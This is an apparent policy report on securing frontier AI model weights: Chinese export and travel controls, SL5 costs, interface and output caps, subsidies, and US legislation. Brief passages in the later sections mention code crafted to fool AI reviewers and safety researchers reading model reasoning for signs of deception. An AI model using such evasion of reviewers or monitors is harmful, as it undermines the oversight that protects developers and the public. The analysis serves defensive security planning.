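In October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of technologies whose export would be banned or restricted. *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft added 23 AI technologies, ranging from model weights to chip designs. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026), a state-media account, says the bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on the country's most sensitive data, and of AI agents that serve defense, vital infrastructure or core government work. Companies would have to register before exporting anything on the list.

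The draft appears to place few restrictions on ordinary models. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that most AI technology would stay free to export, and that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and received permission to publish their models and license them abroad. Neither company immediately confirmed this (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026).

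The rules on hacking could matter more. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software flaws. A strong general model can do both. GLM-5.3, which broke into six versions of the Firefox browser in Epoch AI's tests, was available for download within a week of the draft's publication, so the ministries will have to decide whether the rules cover such a model.

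Webster argues that Beijing could have stopped these releases and evidently didn't consider them an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change Beijing's position, since the state already watches Chinese internet users closely and the strongest models need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change it. In July, analysts quoted in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) warned that a shift might be imminent.

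If Beijing did keep its best models at home, their weights would become worth stealing, and Chinese developers would need to protect them from American intelligence agencies. Much of the difference between the two countries' burdens would then disappear.

### Chinese controls on people

Chinese restrictions already fall heavily on researchers. DeepSeek's senior researchers came under travel controls early in 2026, and by May other private companies were asking their own senior researchers to hand in their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that people doing advanced work the government considers strategically important need official approval to go abroad. In September the government extended the requirement to the spouses and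 children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

These controls are informal, and the accounts of them come from unnamed sources. China also has public rules. Since September 15, 2026, the government can bar citizens from leaving the country if they violate rules on technology exports or endanger "industrial or technological security." It can also bar those who engage in illegal activities abroad from leaving again for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that officials can easily stretch such terms, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

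Secrecy rules may become stricter too. In the summer talks, officials discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offense under the national security law, one source told Reuters. China has also blocked a legal way for a foreign company to acquire know-how. In April it ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup founded in China.

The pattern makes sense for a country whose companies publish their weights. Their remaining secrets are mostly training methods and plans, which are in their engineers' heads. American developers spend more effort guarding the weights, and they can't stop an engineer from taking a job abroad.

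Bloomberg's reporting suggests that travel limits may make Chinese specialists with international ambitions feel they have to choose between staying in China for good and leaving early in their careers. Those who stay also have fewer chances to learn from foreign colleagues.

Gan's model of the AI race gives a rough idea of when such limits would hurt a follower. In the model, a follower six months behind gets about 80 percent of its speed from knowledge that spreads from the leader and 20 percent from its own research.

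| Who adopts security that slows research by 12 percent | Lead settles at |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 6.0 months |
| The leader | 5.1 months |
| The follower, in its own research only | 6.2 months |
| The follower, in its own research and in its use of outside knowledge | 7.0 months |

The leader loses 0.9 months in this model. A follower that keeps full access to outside ideas loses only 0.2 months, because most of its progress doesn't depend on its own laboratory. A follower that cuts itself off loses a full month. Chinese researchers can still read papers and download models, so the loss from today's travel limits is probably much closer to 0.2 months. The loss from an air gap like the one in the draft SL5 standard would be closer to a month.

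### Fear of American attack

Chinese officials also worry that the United States will use AI against them. In a September 2026 article in the journal of China's internet regulator, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He wrote that some countries and organizations can now quickly find many software flaws, automatically connect them into attack paths, and threaten China's critical infrastructure. He didn't claim that anyone had used either model against China.

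In July, two of Reuters' sources had also said that Chinese authorities feared Washington might deploy Mythos against Chinese interests. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, has said that China needs a Mythos of its own.

This fear could lead Chinese developers to adopt strong security even if they had no weights worth stealing, because isolated networks and trusted suppliers also protect against sabotage. But Chen was writing about infrastructure in general, and his article is not evidence that the ministry has told AI companies to isolate their data centers. He also criticized "closed-source ecosystems," a criticism that would apply to China too if it closed its own best models.

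### Who can order a lockdown?

The Chinese government has much more power than an American company to impose security. It can confiscate passports, restrict researchers' families and punish leaks as national security offenses. It could also order several companies to move their work to one place. An American company must stay within employment law when it screens and monitors its staff, and the strictest proposals would bar its foreign researchers from the most sensitive work.

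Scattered sites add to the burden on American developers. The draft SL5 standard forbids network links between enclaves, so a developer that trains across several campuses, rather than on one, would have to reorganize its work.

The US government can impose restrictions too, but it sometimes lacks the means to enforce them precisely. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off worldwide, Reuters reported. The government lifted the controls on Fable after the company added safeguards.

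In the *AI 2027* scenario, this difference in state power lets China reach the top security level for weights in late 2027, a few months before the United States. Dean gives three main reasons:

- China begins merging its AI companies into one national project around mid-2026, which brings in government security early.
- By mid-2027 the project has become centered in a single development zone, while American data centers are far more spread out.
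- Fear of American cyberattacks leads China to isolate its networks and divide up knowledge more aggressively.

The forecast also puts China briefly ahead in protecting algorithmic insights during 2027, partly because it has fewer foreign spies to remove. The last spy in the Chinese project loses access in May 2027, three months before the last spy in the American company does. China then falls behind again, partly because American companies have better AI systems to help with security.

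The forecast has been wrong so far on the first point. In the second half of 2026 Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax were still competing with one another, and DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October from the technology company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. A merger could still happen quickly, but China doesn't appear to have the head start Dean attributed to it.

The forecast also depends on China stealing the best American model in early 2027. Until then, Dean expects Chinese companies to gain more from sharing ideas than from hiding them. Without the theft, China has less reason to lock down, and its developers may keep publishing.

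Legal authority also solves only part of the problem. The CIA had strong legal powers over its staff and still lost its hacking tools from an isolated network. A government can order vetting immediately, but it can't shorten the time needed to design a chip. Some of China's computing power also comes from smuggled Nvidia chips that have passed through several middlemen. An attacker could have tampered with them on the way, and the SL5 standard is meant to exclude such equipment.

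China could probably move its staff and data centers behind a fence faster than an American company could, but that doesn't establish that it would reach SL5 sooner. The forecast difference is a few months, while published estimates of how long SL5 takes differ by years.

### Does the difference argue against American requirements?

Opponents of strict American rules can argue that the rules would slow American developers but not Chinese ones, which would shrink the American lead and help the country the rules were meant to guard against.

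The earlier break-even calculation already assumes that the rival doesn't slow down at all. Under that assumption, a developer with a six-month lead could accept a slowdown of up to 20 percent for a year. If Chinese restrictions slowed Chinese research by 3 percent, the American limit would rise to 23 percent. The unequal burden therefore removes a possible gain for the United States but doesn't lower the 20 percent limit.

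The burden is also unequal largely because the United States has more to protect. Lower security spending by Chinese developers is therefore no reason for American developers to leave their weights unprotected. The useful comparison is between an American developer with strong security and the same developer without it.

The argument against requirements is strongest for models already on sale. A rival can match such a model within months by other means, so securing its weights prevents little, and any slowdown brings little benefit in return. When the lead was four months and a theft would erase little of it, the break-even slowdown was only 5 percent. Requiring SL5 for all American models would probably help Chinese developers on balance.

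Commercial competition supports the same conclusion, though less strongly than it may seem. Kimi K3 costs a third as much to use as Claude Fable 5, according to Xinhua, so American companies already charge much more than their Chinese competitors. Adding 12 percent to the cost of a data center would hardly change that gap, but adding 42 percent might if a developer had to do so at every site that serves customers.

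The argument is weakest for unreleased models, which a rival cannot distill or download. Such a model may be a year ahead of the best Chinese one. If it is, and a theft would erase most of that lead, the break-even slowdown is 40 percent.

A requirement limited to those models would leave American companies free to compete with Chinese open-weight models under ordinary security. It would still slow the research team working on the next model, and that team's speed matters most for the lead. At a 12 percent slowdown, the developer would come out well ahead. With an air gap and strict compartments, it would come out only slightly ahead, and a one-month setup delay would eliminate the difference.

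The formula handles the staffing part of the imbalance worst. China can keep its researchers from leaving, while an American company that tightens its rules may drive away foreign-born researchers, some of whom could join Chinese developers. An American rule that relied mainly on excluding foreign citizens could therefore give China some of the know-how it was meant to protect, even if the weights were never stolen.

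## Can the cost be reduced or shared?

A developer can choose security designs that slow its researchers less, though it can't change how its Chinese rivals work. It may also be able to get others to pay for some of the security.

### Interfaces and output caps

Most employees use a model's answers and never need to handle its weights. Nevo proposes hardening every interface to the weights, including those insiders use, so that no one person can copy or alter them. Most staff would use a reviewed interface with a limited data rate, and only people who need the most flexible access would work on an air-gapped network.

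Interfaces that let some air-gapped work return to normal speed could save a lot of research time. In the earlier illustrative case, where most research is behind an air gap, security doubles the time needed for 60 percent of the work and slows progress by 21 percent. That slowdown shrinks quickly as work returns to normal speed.

| Share of the affected work back at normal speed | Slowdown | Lead lost in a year |
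|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 2.5 months |
| One third | 15% | 1.9 months |
| Two thirds | 9% | 1.0 month |
| Nine tenths | 3% | 0.3 months |

Interfaces work less well for people who study a model's internal workings. They would need one that returns statistics computed inside the enclave, and the security team would have to review every new function they asked for. A dishonest employee could also collect the model's answers and train a copy on them, so the company would have to limit how much each person can ask.

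Output caps restrict use less when the useful results are small. If an agent writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning for every 1,000-token answer, sending out only the answers allows 21 times as many agents to run under the same cap. Under RAND's SL4 cap for a 10-terabyte model, that would be about 1,700 agents instead of 80. But safety researchers read a model's reasoning for signs of deception, and they would have to do that inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that a cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Where it isn't, they would require other controls.

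### Fewer protected models, better hardware

The draft SL5 standard lets each company set the capability thresholds above which a model needs full protection. Less risky models can stay outside the weight enclaves, where researchers can use them much more freely. In the higher-cost case above, security adds $3.6 billion a year to a one-gigawatt site. A company with five such sites would pay $18 billion a year to secure them all, but only $3.6 billion to secure one.

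A company often learns how capable a model is only after training it, when the checkpoints saved along the way have been stored on ordinary systems for months. The company could train its strongest models securely from the start, but they need its largest cluster, which is the most expensive to secure. A company that sets its own capability thresholds for stronger security may also be tempted to put them just above its newest model.

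Hardware with better security features would cost more to buy but slow researchers less. If the features made servers 10 percent more expensive, a site that costs $8.5 billion a year to run would cost about $0.5 billion a year more. The features would be worth buying if they prevented a research slowdown of more than 6 percent, with lost research valued at the site's running cost.

The experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Neither made the top ten for cost-effectiveness, a score that also reflects how much effort a project takes and how much work others are already doing on it. Buyers have little influence over the hardware's design because there are few suppliers, as the Foundation for American Innovation notes. Thiergart and colleagues add that a developer has to approach chip makers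 during product planning.

Developers would have more influence if several of them asked for the same features together. Nevo suggests that the US government help too, by releasing or licensing some of the anti-tamper technology it has so far kept to itself and by running laboratories where specialists try to break into AI hardware.

### Preparing without switching on

Developers can avoid most of the slowdown by preparing the slow parts of SL5 in advance and applying the strict rules only when a model needs them. Nevo would begin with small pilot facilities that run finished models but don't train new ones. Government clients could use the sites for sensitive work while engineers tested individual SL5 components there.

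At Epoch AI's rates, an ordinary 100-megawatt site costs about $0.85 billion a year. With the higher security premium it would cost $1.2 billion, or close to $1.5 billion if a small site needs as many security staff as a large one. Four developers sharing a site would each pay $0.3 billion to $0.4 billion a year, much less than it would cost to close a $50 billion campus for six months while contractors install shielding.

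A pilot that doesn't train models wouldn't answer some of the hardest questions, such as whether a company can inspect the enormous traffic between chips during training, or whether it can train across several sites by carrying encrypted discs between them.

The main weakness of the plan is that a company may not be able to follow rules it has never used. A shielded room can stand empty for two years and still work, but people forget procedures they don't practice. In the six months allowed for the switch, hundreds of researchers would have to get used to escorts, signed code and the two-person rule, probably while their managers pressed them to move faster than ever.

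Some staff would look for ways around the rules. The CIA's programmers shared administrator passwords even though they worked on an isolated network, and the guards at Y-12 had learned to dismiss alarms from working fence sensors. If the plan is untested, the company might also discover ordinary mistakes only after the switch, such as having half the escorts it needs or a quarantine for incoming data that can't keep up.

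Regular practice would help and would delay research only slightly. Two drill weeks a year under rules that slow progress by a third would lose about five days of progress. A company could also keep one research team under the full rules all the time and rotate people through it. Drills are an imperfect test, since people will put up with almost any rule if they know it will end soon.

### AI as security labor

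Much of security work is reading code and logs, which AI models do quickly. Nevo notes that a leading AI company can have up to billions of lines of code. If a skilled reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, one billion lines would take 1,250 people a year. That is roughly ten billion tokens, which a few thousand chips could process in less than a day. A single pass wouldn't find every vulnerability, but the company could run many passes.

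In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. The company gave the model to selected organizations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much the model helped with finding flaws in practice.

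That result favors attackers somewhat, because a defender mainly needs to find flaws and fix them. But defenders benefit from getting the model first. Epoch estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity, so a program like Glasswing gives organizations about that long to repair their software before anyone can download a similar model. A state that stole the restricted model would shorten that period, which is another reason to protect the weights of models that are good at hacking.

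Nevo expects defenders to use the time badly. An attacker can try a new tool the day it appears, while a defender has to evaluate it, get approval, coordinate with other teams and install the fixes on critical systems. But companies can move fairly quickly. The share using AI-powered security systems rose from 17 percent in May 2023 to 55 percent in August 2024, according to figures Nevo cites.

AI could also rewrite old software. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a program called TRACTOR for translating code from C, an older programming language, into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that hackers exploit. Nevo wants DARPA to extend this work so that developers can replace the insecure parts of their software without changing what it does. That would be especially useful for machine-learning software, which relies heavily on outside code. Translation doesn't fix mistakes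 in a program's logic, such as giving the wrong person access.

*AI Security Priorities* warns that AI-written code may spread insecure patterns faster than reviewers can catch them. Thiergart and colleagues point out that code from outside could contain patterns designed to fool AI reviewers. A company that relies on a single model for all its reviews could let the same attack through thousands of times, because a trick that works on one copy of the model works on every copy. Keeping a human reviewer as well would be safer for code that enters a weight enclave, though it would preserve some of the delay.

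AI could make it much cheaper to monitor staff. If 1,000 researchers each run 500 commands a day and a person needs ten seconds to check each one, the company needs about 170 full-time reviewers. If an AI model reads every command and flags one in 1,000, five people can investigate the 500 alerts. But if the company has only one or two spies, nearly all the alerts will be false, and the five reviewers may become as careless as the guards at Y-12.

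### Who could pay?

The government could own the secure sites and let companies use them, as Nevo proposes. *AI Security Priorities* considers the Energy Department's laboratories a natural place to start because they already protect nuclear materials and secret weapons data. A developer would avoid most of the construction cost but would need an agency's cooperation to access its own best model.

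Subsidies would leave the developer in charge. In the earlier invented example, security costing $5 billion was worth $30 billion to society but only $3 billion to the company. A subsidy of a little over $2 billion would be enough to make the company go ahead. In practice, officials wouldn't know how much the company valued the security, and the company would have reason to understate it.

Officials could also offer faster permits in exchange for stronger security. In a 2025 proposal, IFP recommended "Special Compute Zones," where the government would speed up permits and help finance power plants for data centers of at least five gigawatts. In return, companies would have to invest in protection against state attackers. By the Carnegie Endowment's figures, opening a one-gigawatt site a year earlier is worth more than $5 billion, which would cover a 10 percent security premium on a $50 billion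 campus. The government would have to write the conditions carefully, since it loses most of its leverage once the campus is running. IFP judged that President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, which included some security requirements, was too weak to prevent theft of the most important technology.

### Requirements for everyone

Unlike a subsidy, a common rule helps a company whose main worry is that its domestic competitors will keep working at full speed, because it slows them all. *AI Security Priorities* suggests a security baseline for every frontier developer, with permission to deploy a model depending on its security level. Companies that follow verified good practice could get some protection from lawsuits.

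Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and would gain from such rules. RAND had independent reviewers check the recommendations for this kind of bias.

A shared standard can also save money. The Foundation for American Innovation found that AI developers have to treat their sites like traditional data centers or improvise their own controls. It recommends adding AI-specific requirements to existing government catalogs, so that companies can keep using the parts of those catalogs they already follow.

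*AI Security Priorities* estimates that private investment could get a developer to SL3 in about a year and to SL4 in two to three years. It estimates that SL5 would take at least five years, with active help from the national security agencies. Five years from now would be the end of 2031, well after the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. If these estimates are right, the government could reasonably require SL3 from every frontier developer soon, but it would have to start paying for SL5 long before it could require it.

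### What the United States has done

The National Institute of Standards and Technology held a workshop on AI data center security on July 22 and 23, 2026. The program (NIST, 2026) listed talks by Jair Aguirre of RAND on an SL3 standard, Thiergart on the SL5 draft, and CAISI on a framework for data center standards. Luis Cosio of the task force was to present a version of the intelligence agencies' building rules adapted to AI data centers. The standards, framework, and adapted rules are all voluntary. The adapted rules could lower construction costs if they drop requirements that make sense only for offices.

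Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which Congress enacted on December 18, 2025, has more legal force. It requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for its AI and to weigh the costs of the requirements against their benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, a summary in a database of AI laws. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* explains that the framework will become part of the Pentagon's contract rules and its certification program. It will then cover contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon. A frontier developer that wants defense contracts would have to comply, but probably only for the systems it supplies, which might never include the unreleased model that a rival most wants to steal.

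President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026), creates a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. This addresses part of the problem of slow defenders. The order also sets up a voluntary program through which developers can give the government early access to their most capable models. Agencies must protect the models they receive, but the order sets no security requirements for the developers' own copies, and it rules out using this program to create mandatory licensing.

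Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* on October 13 that the administration had not published its AI framework and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. The unpublished text could contain conditions on weight security.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would treat unauthorized access to model weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one was harmed, and give the developer 72 hours to report it, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. The reporting rule would make it harder for a company to hide a theft, but it would not reveal thefts the company hasn't noticed.

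Another House bill would have Congress's auditors examine the measures that protect model weights, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly want the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from foreign theft and sabotage, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. None of these proposals would pay for a developer's security.

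Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (November 30, 2026) that Washington should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to business decisions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation for frontier developers the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its main measures are mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Amodei also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures mainly address dangerous development and don't include a security standard for weights. The assessments could cover theft, and the government could make good security a condition for allowing a training run, but only if the law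 included those provisions.

The waiting period would make weight security more important. For two or three months, the developer would have a model well ahead of its rivals' models without using it to extend its lead. A rival that stole the model during the wait could use it immediately. The wait is shorter than the six months that the SL5 Task Force allows for switching on full protection, so a developer might have to start switching it on before the model was finished.
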